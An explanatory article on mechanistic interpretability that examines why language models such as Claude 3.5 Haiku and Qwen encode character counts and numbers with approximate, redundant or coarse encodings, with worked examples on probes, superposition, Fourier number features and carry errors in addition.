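# Why language models learn redundant, approximate encodings, and which training incentives favour exact ones

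## What exact, approximate and redundant encodings are

An encoding is the pattern of numbers inside a neural network that represents a value, such as a date, a person's name or the length of a line. An exact encoding represents the value precisely, as a digital counter does. An approximate encoding represents it only roughly, and a redundant one spreads it over many overlapping parts, so that no single number represents it. Researchers who study language models, the networks behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, often find encodings that are both approximate and redundant.

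Much of the text that language models learn from, such as old emails, source code and scanned court rulings, has a fixed width, so a line ends when the next word would run past the margin. To predict the line break, a model needs the number of characters already on the line, which its input doesn't give directly. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) reports that Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic language model, represents this count with ten broad, overlapping features. Each feature is active over its own range of counts, whereas a programmer would have stored the count in one eight-bit register.

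### The parts of a language model

A language model takes in text as tokens, chunks of a few characters each, and assigns a probability to every possible next token. Nearly all current models are transformers. At each token position, a transformer keeps a list of numbers called the residual stream, which has thousands of entries in a large model. The network is a stack of layers, each of which adds its output to the stream. Inside a layer, attention heads bring in information from earlier positions in the text. Neurons do much of the remaining computation. Each neuron takes a weighted sum of its inputs and passes it through a simple nonlinear function to get its activation. The simplest such function is the ReLU, which leaves positive sums unchanged and turns negative ones into zero.

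A feature is a property of the input that the network represents and uses, such as "the line is 42 characters long". In the simplest picture, each feature has a direction, which is a fixed list of numbers that the network scales by the feature's value and adds to the residual stream. Features don't interfere with each other if their directions are at right angles. But a space of *n* dimensions has only *n* such directions, so if a network has more features than dimensions, some of their directions must overlap.

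A readout is the map a later part of the network uses to recover a value from its encoding. A linear readout is a weighted sum. A probe is a separate readout that a researcher fits to test whether a value is encoded.

Training produces these encodings without anyone choosing them. It starts from random weights and measures the model's mistakes with a loss, which for language models is usually the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave the correct next token. Gradient descent then repeatedly adjusts every weight slightly in the direction that would lower the loss. Engineers often add a regulariser, which favours some solutions over others for reasons besides the loss itself. Examples are a penalty on large weights and dropout, which switches off random neurons during training.

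### Two properties, four combinations

"Rough and spread out" describes an encoding by two separate properties, its exactness and its redundancy. Exactness depends on the error a stated readout makes, while redundancy depends on how much of the value one can still read after part of the encoding is removed. A network can have both properties, either one alone, or neither, and a count from 0 to 149 is enough to show all four cases.

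Eight neurons, each on or off, can store the count as an eight-digit binary number. They can form 256 patterns, and a weighted sum with weights 128, 64, 32 and so on down to 1 recovers the number exactly. But an error in any one neuron changes the result. The count 42 is 32 + 8 + 2, so if the neuron for 32 turns off, the sum gives 10.

If the network stores those digits three times, in 24 neurons, and the readout takes a majority vote on each digit, it can still recover the exact count even after any one neuron fails. The sixteen extra neurons don't let the network represent anything more about the line.

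An encoding can instead save neurons by rounding the count to the nearest multiple of ten. That leaves sixteen possible values, from 0 to 150, which four binary digits can hold. The error averages 2.5 characters, and no readout can do much better, because counts such as 38 and 42 produce the same pattern. This encoding is fragile too. If the digit worth 80 is lost, a count of 84 is read as 0.

An encoding could instead use ten broad, noisy detectors with centres 15 characters apart, from 7.5 to 142.5. Each detector's activation is 1 at its centre and falls linearly to 0 at a distance of 30 characters, with independent noise of typical size 0.2. The activation changes by 1/30 per character, so this noise gives one detector's estimate a typical error of 6 characters. Away from the two ends, every count is within range of four detectors. Which side of each centre the count is on can be read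 from their combined activations, and averaging the four estimates then halves the error to 3 characters. Removing one of the four detectors raises the error only to 6/√3, or about 3.5 characters.

| Encoding of a count from 0 to 149 | Neurons | Error when whole | Error after one neuron fails | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eight binary digits | 8 | none | up to 128 | exact, not redundant |
| The same digits three times | 24 | none | none | exact, redundant |
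| Nearest multiple of ten | 4 | up to 5 | up to 84 | approximate, not redundant |
| Ten broad, noisy detectors | 10 | about 3 | about 3.5 | approximate, redundant |

The detectors' encoding is approximate because they are noisy; their breadth alone wouldn't make it so. With a tenth of the noise, the same ten detectors would place the count to within about 0.3 of a character, close enough to identify the right number nine times out of ten. Cognitive scientists have long called this arrangement a coarse code, and LibreTexts' *Local versus Distributed Representations* lists high accuracy through pooling as one of its properties.

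### Exact for which readout, and for which task

Whether an encoding counts as exact depends on how it is read. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives a very small example, in which two features, each on or off, share a single number *h*, equal to the first feature minus the second. So *h* is 1 if only the first is on, −1 if only the second is on, and 0 if neither is. A ReLU readout gets all three cases right by taking the positive part of *h* for the first feature and the positive part of −*h* for the second. It fails only when both are on, because *h* is then 0 again. If each feature is on independently for one input in a hundred, both are on for one input in ten thousand.

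Readouts are usually scored by R², the share of a value's variance that the readout explains. A score of 1 is perfect, and 0 is no better than always guessing the average. The ReLU readout here scores about 0.99. A linear readout of the same *h* can't score above 0.5, however rare the features become, because half the variation in *h* always comes from the other feature. Someone who tried only a linear probe might conclude that the network had discarded most of the information about the two features.

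Binary digits are ideal for a weighted sum that returns the count, but they are a bad format for a neuron that should respond only to counts near 60, say from 55 to 65. A single weighted sum with a threshold can't do this, because 63 and 64 would have to pass while 0 and 127 failed. In both pairs, each binary digit is 1 in exactly one of the two numbers, so the weighted sums for the two pairs have the same total. With the broad detectors, adding the outputs of the two on either side of 60 is enough to do the job approximately. An encoding that looks wasteful beside a register may therefore be the convenient one for whatever the next layer has to compute.

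We also need to specify how much error the task can tolerate. Suppose the margin is at 50 characters, the line has 42, and the next word takes 8 including its space. The word just fits, but it wouldn't if the line had 43, so an error of one character can make the prediction wrong. If the next word is "of", an error of five characters does no harm.

An encoding can be approximate even when a probe scores very well on it. Gurnee and colleagues fitted a linear probe for the character count to an early layer's residual stream and got an R² of 0.985. If counts were spread evenly from 1 to 150, their standard deviation would be about 43 characters, so the unexplained 1.5 per cent of the variance would leave a typical error of 43 × √0.015, or about 5 characters. A second kind of probe in the same study, which picks one of 150 possible counts, also had a root-mean-square error of 5. Both R² and root-mean-square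 error are averages, so a readout can score very well on them and still fail every time on the same rare input, as the ReLU readout does when both features are on.

### Testing for redundancy

A probe's error measures how exact an encoding is. Testing for redundancy requires ablation, in which the researcher deletes part of the encoding, or overwrites it with something uninformative, and checks what is still readable.

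Deleting the whole encoding tests whether the network uses it. When Gurnee and colleagues removed the few dimensions that carry the character count, predictions got worse mainly where the next token was a line break, which is good evidence that the network uses those dimensions. A probe can't provide that evidence. *Distributed Representations* (Olah, 2023) gives the example of a network with one neuron for each combination of colour and shape. A linear probe for "red" would succeed there by adding up the neurons for the red shapes, though it would be odd to say the network has a feature for red.

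Partial ablation can show that information is redundant even when the network's computation depends on a single copy of it. Suppose a network holds three copies of the binary digits but its later layers use only one. After that copy is deleted, a newly fitted probe can still recover the exact count from the other two. The network's predictions fail, however, because its own readout still relies on the deleted copy. A study that reports redundancy should therefore state whether it kept the old readout or fitted a new one.

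*Redundancy* also has at least three senses in information theory, according to *What Is Redundancy?* (2026): several variables suffice to predict an outcome, one variable is irrelevant once the others are known, or several inputs carry overlapping information about the output. Survival after removal, which is closest to the second sense, is the useful definition here because one can test it on a trained network.

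### Distributed, superposed, polysemantic

Three neighbouring terms often stand in for redundancy, and none of them means it.

*Distributed representation* is the oldest of these terms. In *Distributed Representations*, Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart (1986) defined it as a representation in which each entity is a pattern over many units and each unit takes part in many entities. They contrasted it with a local representation, which has one unit per entity. Overlap between patterns causes interference, where storing or reading one item disturbs another. Overlap also helps the network generalise, a benefit unrelated to saving space. If a network learns that chimpanzees like onions, and its pattern for gorillas is similar, its predictions about gorillas change too. Hinton and colleagues pointed out that perfectly separate patterns would remove both the interference and this generalisation.

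Olah distinguishes two ways to spread the representation of an object over several neurons, composition and superposition. With four colours and four shapes, a local code needs sixteen neurons, one for each coloured shape. Composition needs eight, one for each colour and one for each shape, and represents a red square by switching on the neurons for red and square. Four neurons are enough if each of the sixteen objects gets its own arbitrary pattern of on and off. This is the most extreme form of superposition, and a linear readout can no longer pick out most colours or shapes. Neither strategy is meant to protect against the loss of a neuron.

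A *polysemantic* neuron responds to several unrelated things. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) treated such neurons as a result of superposition, in which a model represents more features than it has dimensions. Polysemantic neurons are very common. The essay *Superposition is not “just” neuron polysemanticity* cites an attempt to have GPT-4 explain the neurons of GPT-2, an older and much smaller model. The short explanations captured more than half the variance for only 5,203 of some 307,000 neurons. The essay's main point is that polysemanticity is an observation and superposition is one explanation for it. Shi and colleagues give the simplest example of polysemanticity without superposition. Two neurons store one feature each, and both feature directions are then rotated by 45 degrees. Each neuron now responds to both features, but the directions are still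 at right angles, no information is lost, and the encoding is not redundant.

Superposition and redundancy are the easiest pair to confuse, because both can involve several neurons responding to one feature. They spend those neurons in opposite ways. Superposition packs more features into a space, and redundancy spends extra space on one feature. Ten neurons show the difference. Give every feature a codeword of two neurons, and suppose that only one feature is active at a time. If the pairs don't overlap, there is room for five features. When one neuron fails silently, its partner still lights up, and the partner belongs to only one feature. If instead every possible pair is in use, the same ten neurons hold 45 features. Now a lone active neuron could belong to any of nine codewords. The features have two neurons each in both designs, so counting neurons per feature would not tell them apart.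 (A readout that knew which neuron had failed could work out the answer in the crowded design too. Redundancy, like exactness, partly depends on the readout.)

Researchers have studied both uses of codewords. Adler, Alistarh and Shavit (2025), in *Towards Combinatorial Interpretability of Neural Computation*, found packing in small networks that compute logical formulas. Each feature has a codeword, and slight overlaps between codewords let many features share a layer. Marshall and Kirchner (2024), in *Understanding polysemanticity in neural networks through coding theory*, analysed codes that give up some capacity to spread information, so that a network can recover when dropout erases neurons. Confusingly, they call the code that recovers "polysemantic" and one that doesn't "superposition".

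There is some evidence that backup copies and new features compete for neurons. In *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025) measured superposition as the number of effective features per neuron, so five features in two neurons score 2.5. They found that dropout lowers the score, as one would expect if neurons holding backup copies were unavailable for new features. However, the score depends on how well the features were identified.

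Now that the terms are distinguished, the puzzle about the character count becomes two questions. The first is whether language models really store numbers and facts approximately and redundantly, or only seem to, partly because of the particular probes used and partly because individual components look coarse until they are added together. The second is what in training would push a network towards each kind of encoding. Limited width, the shape of the loss, weight penalties, noise and gradient descent itself are all candidates, and a pressure that makes an encoding less exact need not make it more redundant.

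## How language models encode counts and numbers

Claude 3.5 Haiku encodes the character count approximately, though more precisely than its ten broad features suggest. By contrast, researchers can read many of the numbers that appear in the text, such as the 42 in "42 apples", almost exactly from inside a model. The encodings used in arithmetic fall between these two in precision.

### The character count in Claude 3.5 Haiku

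Gurnee and colleagues replaced the line breaks in ordinary prose with new ones at fixed widths from 15 to 150 characters. By the third line of such a text, Haiku, a model from 2024, predicts the breaks correctly with high probability. To find out how, the researchers trained a crosscoder, a second network that rewrites Haiku's activations as a sum of a few features from a dictionary of ten million. Ten of these features rise and fall smoothly with the character count. One is active from about 35 to 55 characters and another from about 45 to 65, so at most counts two are active at once. The ranges get wider further along the line. Dictionaries of other sizes contained features with very similar ranges, so the ten are not an accident of one training run.

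The encoding is continuous, although the features divide it into ten pieces. For each count from 1 to 150, the researchers averaged the residual stream over all tokens with that count. They then applied principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which a set of vectors varies most. Six directions accounted for 95 per cent of the variance. In that six-dimensional space, the 150 averages trace a single twisting curve, with the ten features spaced along it. Mixing the two or three features active at a given count reproduces the curve closely, with slight kinks where the features sit.

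This explains how a linear fit can reach an R² of 0.985 even though the counts don't lie on a straight line. A curve can twist in five dimensions and still rise steadily in a sixth. How precisely a probe can locate a count on a smooth curve depends on how far individual tokens scatter around it, so the probe error of about five characters doesn't follow from there being only ten features. The probes read the stream after layer 1, the second layer (numbering starts at 0). Over the next layers, each count's vector comes to resemble those of a narrower range of neighbouring counts, so later layers probably work with an error below five characters.

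The curve also affects what Haiku writes. On a prompt whose last line had 42 characters, Gurnee and colleagues replaced the six-dimensional part of the activations with its average for a different count. This changed whether Haiku predicted a line break.

### How attention heads build and use the count

Five attention heads in layer 0 do most of the early counting, and each roughly estimates the line's length so far in characters. For the first few tokens of a line, a head attends only to the previous line break. After that, it spreads its attention over recent tokens. One head switches after about four tokens, and the others switch at different points. Each head's output reflects roughly how many tokens the line has so far, up to a limit. The head in effect multiplies that number by the average token length of about four characters, then corrects a little if the recent tokens are longer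 or shorter than average.

The output of each of the five layer-0 heads varies almost along a straight line, but the sum of their outputs follows a curve. Gurnee and colleagues read the count from this sum with an R² of 0.93, and from eleven heads in the first two layers with an R² of 0.97. If the counts are spread evenly from 1 to 150, those scores correspond to typical errors of about 11 and 7 characters. The layer-1 heads add their own rough estimates and also refine the estimate from layer 0.

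Haiku then compares the count with the width of the line, using attention heads called boundary heads. An attention head compares a vector from the current token with vectors from earlier tokens, and the results determine how strongly it attends to each one. A boundary head's weights rotate the curve for the character count so that each count lines up with a slightly larger line width. The head therefore attends strongly to the previous line break when the current line is nearly full, whatever the line width.

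One such head isn't enough. Gurnee and colleagues describe three in the same layer, each with a different offset:

| Boundary head | Characters remaining over which its output varies most |
|---|---|
| Head 0 | 0 to 10, and 15 to 20 |
| Head 1 | 10 to 20 |
| Head 2 | 5 to 15 |

Head 0 alone gives similar outputs for 5 and for 17 characters remaining, but the sum of all three heads' outputs separates every value in the range. The heads mostly cover different parts of the range, with some overlap, so some information would probably survive the loss of one head. However, only head 0's output varies much over the last five characters, where many line breaks are decided. Haiku has similar sets of about three heads at other layers, which are better candidates for redundancy, though similar offsets don't prove that one set could replace another.

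Haiku predicts a line break by combining the number of characters remaining in the line with the length of the word it is about to write. These two quantities vary along nearly perpendicular directions, so a flat boundary can separate cases where the word fits from cases where it doesn't. On real text, a boundary the researchers drew in three dimensions ranked a true line break above a non-break 91 per cent of the time. Some of the error comes from Haiku's uncertainty about the next word.

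Haiku's character count is easier to disrupt than a counter that added one for every character would be. Inserting "@@" into the prompt, without changing the length of the line, disrupted the model's prediction of a line break, which had started with a probability of 0.79. In records of changes to computer code, "@@" marks a place where it can make sense to restart the count, and the counting heads attended to it as they normally would to a line break. Most of the 180 other character pairs tested had only moderate effects.

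### Why the count lies on a curve

Gurnee and colleagues explain the curve as a compromise between resolution and the number of dimensions. It winds through six dimensions, which keeps all the vectors at a similar length and still leaves a gap between neighbouring counts. If Haiku stored the count along one direction instead, neighbouring counts would need a minimum gap to stand out from the noise, so 150 counts would need a line 149 gaps long, and the vectors for high counts would be far longer than those for low ones. Transformers also rescale the residual stream to a standard length before most computations, so little besides the vector's direction remains, and moving along a straight line can turn that direction through at most 180 degrees. Giving each count its own perpendicular direction would keep all 150 fully separate but use 150 dimensions.

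Winding has a side effect, which the researchers call ringing. The vector for one count resembles those of its neighbours, points away from those somewhat further off, and resembles some that are further still. The researchers reproduced this pattern without a language model by taking 150 vectors, each similar only to its neighbours, and compressing them into five dimensions. Ringing is therefore expected if few dimensions are available, but the match doesn't prove that a shortage of dimensions caused it in Haiku.

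The extra dimensions also help the boundary heads compare the count with the line width. With a single dimension, a head could compare them only by multiplying two numbers, and the product would keep growing, with no natural point at which to signal the end of the line. The boundary heads use a rotation instead, which needs at least two dimensions.

### The same count in open models

T-Tech's *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* (2026) repeated much of the experiment on open-weight models. The team wrapped 1,000 web documents at 150 characters and fitted a linear probe for the character count at every layer.

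| Model | Correct predictions where a line break belongs | Best linear R² | Layer of best R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 78% | 0.87 | 11 |
| Qwen3-8B | 63% | 0.85 | 5 |
| Pythia-410m | 64% | 0.72 | 6 |
| Pythia-160m | 36% | 0.74 | 3 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 64–75% (all Gemma-3 sizes) | 0.49 | 18 |
| GPT-2 | 12–20% (all sizes) | 0.36 | 6 |

The open models' encoding has the same general form as Haiku's. In the stronger ones, the average vectors follow a smooth curve in order of position. The team also looked for individual features that vary with position in Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B and GPT-2, and found that the peaks of the top twenty cover almost the whole line. So models other than Anthropic's also have a bank of overlapping detectors. Size doesn't determine whether a model learns this encoding. The largest GPT-2 gets 20 per cent of the line breaks right, while the much smaller Pythia-410m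 gets 64 per cent. T-Tech suspects that the training data make the difference.

The open models differ from Haiku in where the count is and how well a linear probe can read it. In Haiku, the probe's R² is already 0.985 after layer 1, whereas in every open model the best layer comes after the first two. Three dimensions, rather than Haiku's six, hold 94 to 98 per cent of the variance in every open model except GPT-2.

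T-Tech used a single line width, which may explain some of this. The number of characters already on the line and the number remaining always added up to 150, so a probe for the first quantity would work just as well on a network that stored only the second, which models may compute later. Gurnee and colleagues varied the width, so they could tell the two apart.

The linear probes' R² scores are also a poor guide to how well the models do the task. Pythia-160m has a slightly higher R² than Pythia-410m but gets far fewer breaks right. Even Gemma-2's R² of 0.87 implies a typical error of about 16 characters, which seems too coarse for a model that gets 78 per cent of the breaks right, although T-Tech's accuracy measure doesn't penalise breaks predicted too early. A linear probe may be the wrong tool for a curved encoding, as it turns out to be for numbers written in the text.

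### Waves and helices

Several families of models have a separate token for every whole number from 0 to 999. A model first looks up each token's embedding, a fixed list of values, so its only initial information about 42 is the embedding of "42".

Researchers have found Fourier features in language models' number embeddings. A Fourier feature places a number *n* on a circle, *n*/*T* of a full turn from the starting point, where *T* is the period. With a period of 10, the numbers 42 and 52 land on the same point, so the feature gives only the last digit. A period of 2 gives only whether the number is odd or even. A period of 1,000 gives a rough idea of its size.

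*Close enough?* (Bolton, Tilaye and Day, 2026) recounts that Zhou and colleagues (2024) found wave-like number features in GPT-2-XL, GPT-J and Phi-2, all of which are small or old models by now. During addition, layers of neurons used slow waves to approximate the size of the answer, and attention layers used fast waves for remainders, such as the remainder after dividing by 10, which is the last digit. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) found that models represent numbers on a helix, which combines circles with a straight component that grows with the number. To add *a* and *b*, a model manipulates their helices to build the helix for their sum.

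Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025) describes a similar split between approximate and exact computation in Claude 3.5 Haiku. When the model adds 36 and 59, one path estimates the size of the sum while a parallel path computes its exact last digit, 5. Neither path alone determines the answer, but together they give 95.

A wave in a model's number embeddings doesn't show that the model can use it. In *Convergent Evolution*, Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found waves of periods 2, 5 and 10 even in a plain tally of how often each number occurs in the training text. They trained a transformer and an LSTM, an older type of network, on the same 10 billion tokens, each with about 300 million parameters. The LSTM's embeddings had the stronger wave of period 10, yet a linear probe could read the last digit from them no better than chance. The same kind of probe got about 87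 per cent of last digits right from the transformer's embeddings. In the LSTM, the embeddings of numbers with the same last digit differed so much in other ways that the probe couldn't use the wave to tell the digits apart.

Studies that report only a spectrum are therefore weak evidence of a usable encoding. But the waves in established models pass the stricter test. Fu and colleagues report that probes recover a number's remainder after division by 2, 5 and 10 almost perfectly in models from 124 million to 671 billion parameters.

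### How the wrong probe makes an exact encoding look coarse

In *Pre-trained Language Models Learn Remarkably Accurate Representations of Numbers*, Kadlčík, Štefánik and colleagues (2025) argue that earlier linear probes read whole numbers inaccurately because of flaws in the probes, not because language models represent numbers vaguely. They compared four probes on the embeddings of 0 to 999 from Llama 3, Phi 4 and OLMo 2 models. Two probes used a single weighted sum, one of them on a logarithmic scale. The third assumed that numbers have a binary structure, and the fourth that they have a structure of sines and cosines. The sinusoidal probe was consistently the most accurate, and its accuracy was nearly perfect on most of the models.

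A probe can identify a thousand numbers exactly from any thousand different vectors if it memorises which is which. To rule out memorisation, the researchers fitted each probe on some numbers and tested it on others, which it could decode only if their embeddings followed the same pattern as the rest. They also tried the probes on random vectors and on embeddings assigned to the wrong numbers, and the accuracy was zero.

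A linear probe can badly understate how precisely a network encodes numbers. Suppose that a network encodes each number from 0 to 999 by its position on three circles, with periods of 10, 100 and 1,000. Each position is given by a sine and a cosine, so the encoding has six values, and a linear probe has to recover *n* as a weighted sum of them. The circle with period 1,000 accounts for 6/π², or 61 per cent, of the variance in *n*, and the other two add less than 1 per cent between them. The standard deviation of *n* is 289, so the typical error is 289 × √0.386, or about 180. The encoding would therefore seem barely able to separate 300 from 450.

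Another probe takes the same six values but uses the known sine and cosine pattern for each of the 1,000 candidates. It computes how well the values match each pattern and picks the best match. The patterns of any two candidates are at least 0.6 apart, so this probe almost never makes a mistake, even with noise of typical size 0.05 on every value. Each matching score is a weighted sum, and the only extra step is to choose the largest. A language model scores its candidates for the next token in much the same way, so this readout is realistic.

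The sinusoidal probe does poorly on OLMo 2 32B, whose embeddings show little of the wave pattern. Yet the model gets only 0.05 per cent of additions wrong when both numbers are below 500, so its encoding is presumably precise but in some other format. Probes can therefore confirm that information is present, but a poor score may only mean that the researcher assumed the wrong format.

*Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers* (Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues, 2025) extended the test from the embeddings to every layer, using numbers in ordinary sentences. Its sinusoidal probes exceeded 90 per cent accuracy in most cases, and most of the weak results were in the first and last layers. The study covered six models, none with more than 30 billion parameters.

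It also compares a suitable readout with an unsuitable one. A number too long for one token is split across several, and the researchers tried to recover the earlier pieces from the activations at the last token. TunedLens, a general-purpose tool that translates the activations of inner layers into predicted tokens, recovered pieces at most two tokens back, and only about half of them. On the same task in Llama 3.2 1B, a sinusoidal probe recovered the immediately preceding piece 99 per cent of the time. But its accuracy fell quickly for numbers of more than three tokens and was close to zero for a piece five tokens back.

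An exact encoding of the inputs doesn't guarantee a correct answer. For Llama 3 1B, the sinusoidal probe misread just four of the thousand embeddings, those for 0, 4, 977 and 999. When Kadlčík and colleagues adjusted these four to fit the pattern, the error rate on additions involving them fell from 17.6 to 13.0 per cent, so the poor fit had caused some of the errors. But only about 5 per cent of that model's addition errors involved a misread number, and the share was below half for every model compared. Most of the errors must therefore arise later, in the calculation.

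### What mistakes in addition show

A language model writes the answer to a sum from left to right, so it has to produce each digit before the digits to its right, which might carry into it. *The Shape of Addition* (Wen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested Qwen3-4B, a 4-billion-parameter model, on 10,000 sums of three ten-digit numbers. The model got about 86 per cent of the digits right, and many of the wrong ones were off by one.

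In their explanation, the model holds an estimate of what they call the carry potential, Φ, rather than the carry as a whole number. For a given column, Φ is the sum of the digits in the next column to the right divided by 10, plus the sum in the column after that divided by 100, and so on. In 123 + 392 + 136, the tens digits add up to 14 and the units digits to 11, so the potential at the hundreds column is 1.4 + 0.11 = 1.51. Rounding down gives the correct carry of 1.

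Wen and colleagues propose that the model rounds down a noisy version of Φ. If δ is the fractional part of Φ and σ is the typical size of the noise, the chance of an off-by-one error is

*P*(error) = *Q*(δ/σ) + *Q*((1 − δ)/σ),

where *Q*(*x*) is the probability that a standard normal variable exceeds *x*. The first term covers carries that come out too low and the second those that come out too high. The best fit to Qwen's errors has σ of about 0.05. At that noise level, a potential of 1.51 is ten standard deviations from the nearest whole number, and errors practically never happen. At 1.90 the chance is 2 per cent, and at 1.95 it is 16 per cent. The sum 123 + 392 + 184 = 699 has a potential of 1.99 at the hundreds column, which would give an error 42 per cent of the time. (Qwen may well do better on such a short sum, because the noise estimate comes from ten-digit ones.)

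The measured errors are indeed more common near whole numbers than between them. The formula accounts for 80 per cent of the variation in the error rate, which is good for a curve with one adjustable value, although the fit covers only off-by-one errors. The word "noise" is slightly misleading, because a network computes essentially the same activations each time it receives the same input. The noise is variation from one sum to the next that Φ doesn't account for. The researchers suggest that attention spread over a long input and interference between features both contribute, but they didn't isolate either cause.

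Their probes also show that Qwen encodes a column's own sum more reliably than the carry. A probe on the last layer read the last digit of the column sum correctly 98.6 per cent of the time. The researchers then rebuilt the model's answers from two probe readings, one for the column sum and one for the carry potential. This got 86.7 per cent of digits right, hardly better than the model itself. Replacing the carry reading with the true carry raised the accuracy to 96.0 per cent, while replacing the column-sum reading with the true sum raised it only to 90.5. Like the character count in Haiku, the carry depends on many positions in the text, which may be why both are encoded approximately.

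Larger models make some of the same mistakes. In *AI-rithmetic*, Bie, Dick and colleagues (2026) asked several models to add two numbers of up to 100 digits and write just the answer. They counted "close carry" errors, in which a model carries from a column that adds up to 9 or fails to carry from one that adds up to 10. Those totals lie on either side of the carry boundary, where the noisy estimate would be least reliable. Most of Claude Opus 4.1's errors were close carry errors. They occurred largely independently, so the probability of getting an addition with *n* close carries right is about (1 − *p*)ⁿ, where *p* is the chance of getting one of them wrong.

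GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro mostly failed instead by misaligning the two numbers, as if one had shifted a few places. This has more to do with how the digits are grouped into tokens than with how precisely the model holds a value. Together, the two types account for 88 per cent of Opus 4.1's errors, 63 per cent of GPT-5's and 92 per cent of Gemini's. All three models date from 2025 and now have successors, so these results don't show how often the newest models make such mistakes.

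### Multiplication breaks the pattern

Bolton and colleagues tested whether noisy carries also explain errors in multiplication, which ends in an addition when done by hand. They tested this on 16,991 multiplications with five recent but small models. When Qwen3.5-2B multiplied pairs of two-digit numbers, the best fit of the noisy carry formula had an R² of −1.74, which means the formula predicted the error rates less well than their average would have. Multiplication is a hard test for the formula because it involves several partial products and its carry potential can reach 17, whereas for three-number addition it stays below 3.

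Qwen3.5-2B's wrong answers were still close, with errors averaging 1.1 per cent of the correct product. This mainly confirms that the leading digits are usually right, though it may also be evidence of an approximate sense of magnitude. The product of two two-digit numbers averages about 3,000, so a tens digit that is off by two changes it by 20, or 0.7 per cent.

Qwen3.5-2B got 3,542 tens digits wrong, but 92.7 per cent of them had the same parity as the correct digit (both odd or both even). A wrong digit chosen at random would have the same parity about 44 per cent of the time.

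| Model | Wrong tens digits that are odd or even as they should be | Products correct |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-2B | 93% | 56% |
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | 69% | 61% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 68% | 50% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 45% | 25% |
| Gemma-4-E2B | 44% | 29% |

Fourier features would naturally explain this pattern. Parity and the remainder after division by 5 together determine a digit. A model that keeps the period-2 wave intact but loses the period-5 wave might write 4 or 8 instead of 6, but not 5 or 7. Part of its encoding of the digit would then be nearly exact and another part badly wrong. In the highest columns, the pattern disappears and most errors are off by one, as in addition.

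This explanation doesn't easily account for Llama and Gemma, whose wrong digits match no more often than chance. Štefánik and colleagues found sinusoidal encodings in Llama models too, so these encodings can't be enough to produce the effect. Bolton and colleagues note that Llama groups up to three digits in one token, whereas Qwen reads each digit separately, but Llama still didn't show the effect when they put spaces between its digits. Llama and Gemma also get most of the products wrong, and if they are often close to guessing, their errors may have little structure. The study looked only at the models' answers. Probing the inner layers for whether a digit is odd or even, on the problems that each model gets wrong, could show whether Qwen keeps that information after it has lost the digit itself.

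## How many coarse parts can give one precise value

The errors in Qwen's products suggest that a model can lose one part of its encoding of a digit and keep another. Several imprecise parts can together encode a precise value, provided that their errors differ and the readout uses all of them.

### Coarse coding

Hinton and colleagues analysed a simple case in 1986. Each detector covers a round zone in a space of possible inputs, such as the positions of a dot on a plane, and is on when the input falls inside its zone and off otherwise. The zones overlap, and their centres are placed at random. As the dot moves along a straight line, the pattern of active detectors changes every time the dot crosses the edge of a zone, so the number of edges along the line measures how accurately the detectors locate the dot.

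Suppose 1,000 detectors with a radius of 0.05 cover a square with sides of length 1. A line across the square passes through about 100 of their zones, those whose centres are within 0.05 of it. It enters and leaves each one, so it crosses about 200 edges, which are 0.005 apart on average. Together, the detectors can locate the dot to within about 0.005, a tenth of the radius of a single detector. Doubling the radius doubles the number of edges to about 400. By comparison, 1,000 squares that don't overlap would divide each side into only about 32 steps.

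For *n* detectors of radius *r* in a space of *k* dimensions, the general rule is

accuracy ∝ *n r*^(*k* − 1).

Hinton and colleagues give the example of a short edge in three-dimensional space, which takes six numbers to describe. In six dimensions, doubling the radius of the detectors makes the encoding 2⁵, or 32, times as accurate. If the detectors did not overlap, a million of them would divide each dimension into only ten steps.

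In one dimension the exponent is zero, so the radius makes no difference. Each zone is an interval with two ends, and widening it moves the ends apart without adding more. Lecture slides from the University of Toronto state the same exception and express the rule as a reduction in the number of neurons. If the coarse zones are three times as wide as the fine ones they replace, the number of neurons falls by a factor of 3 in two dimensions, and by the same rule it would fall by a factor of 3⁵, or 243, in six.

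Making noisy, graded detectors broader can even reduce accuracy in one dimension. The ten broad detectors described earlier, each with a reach of 30 characters, locate a count to within about 3 characters. If their reach were 15 characters, their activation would change twice as fast, and one detector's typical error would fall from 6 characters to 3. Only two would be in range of most counts, instead of four, but averaging them would still reduce the error to 3/√2, or about 2.1 characters. The narrower detectors would be less redundant, though. Losing one of the two would raise the error by at least 40 per cent, whereas losing one of the four broad detectors raises it by 15 per cent. A character count has only one dimension, so the need for precision can't by itself explain why Haiku's features for it are broad.

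Broad detectors gain accuracy in higher dimensions because each one is on more often. A detector that is on for one input in a thousand conveys about 0.01 bits of information on average. One with a radius of 0.1 in the unit square is on for about 3 per cent of inputs and conveys about 0.2 bits. (The total for all the detectors is less than the sum, because neighbouring detectors overlap.)

A network could also locate the dot with two separate groups of detectors, one for its horizontal position and one for its vertical position, with accuracy proportional to the number of detectors. This fails if there are two dots, because the detectors give two horizontal and two vertical positions without indicating which belong together. Detectors for zones of the plane avoid the problem as long as the dots are far enough apart. Hinton and colleagues suggest, as a rule of thumb, making zones about as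 wide as the distance between inputs present at the same time. If many inputs fall in each zone, the pattern no longer distinguishes one arrangement from another, so coarse coding suits features that are rarely active together.

### Averaging, and errors that the parts share

Another way to get a precise value is to average several rough estimates of it. Suppose *n* estimates each have a typical error of *s*, and the errors of any two have a correlation of *r*. The variance of their sum consists of *n* terms of *s*², one for each estimate, and *n*(*n* − 1) terms of *rs*², one for each ordered pair. Dividing by *n*² gives the variance of the average:

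*s*²(1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)/*n*.

If 25 estimates of a line's length each have a typical error of 5 characters, and the correlation *r* between any two errors is 0 because they are independent, the average has a typical error of 5/√25, or 1 character. If *r* is 0.2, the variance of the average's error is 5.8 and its typical error is about 2.4 characters.

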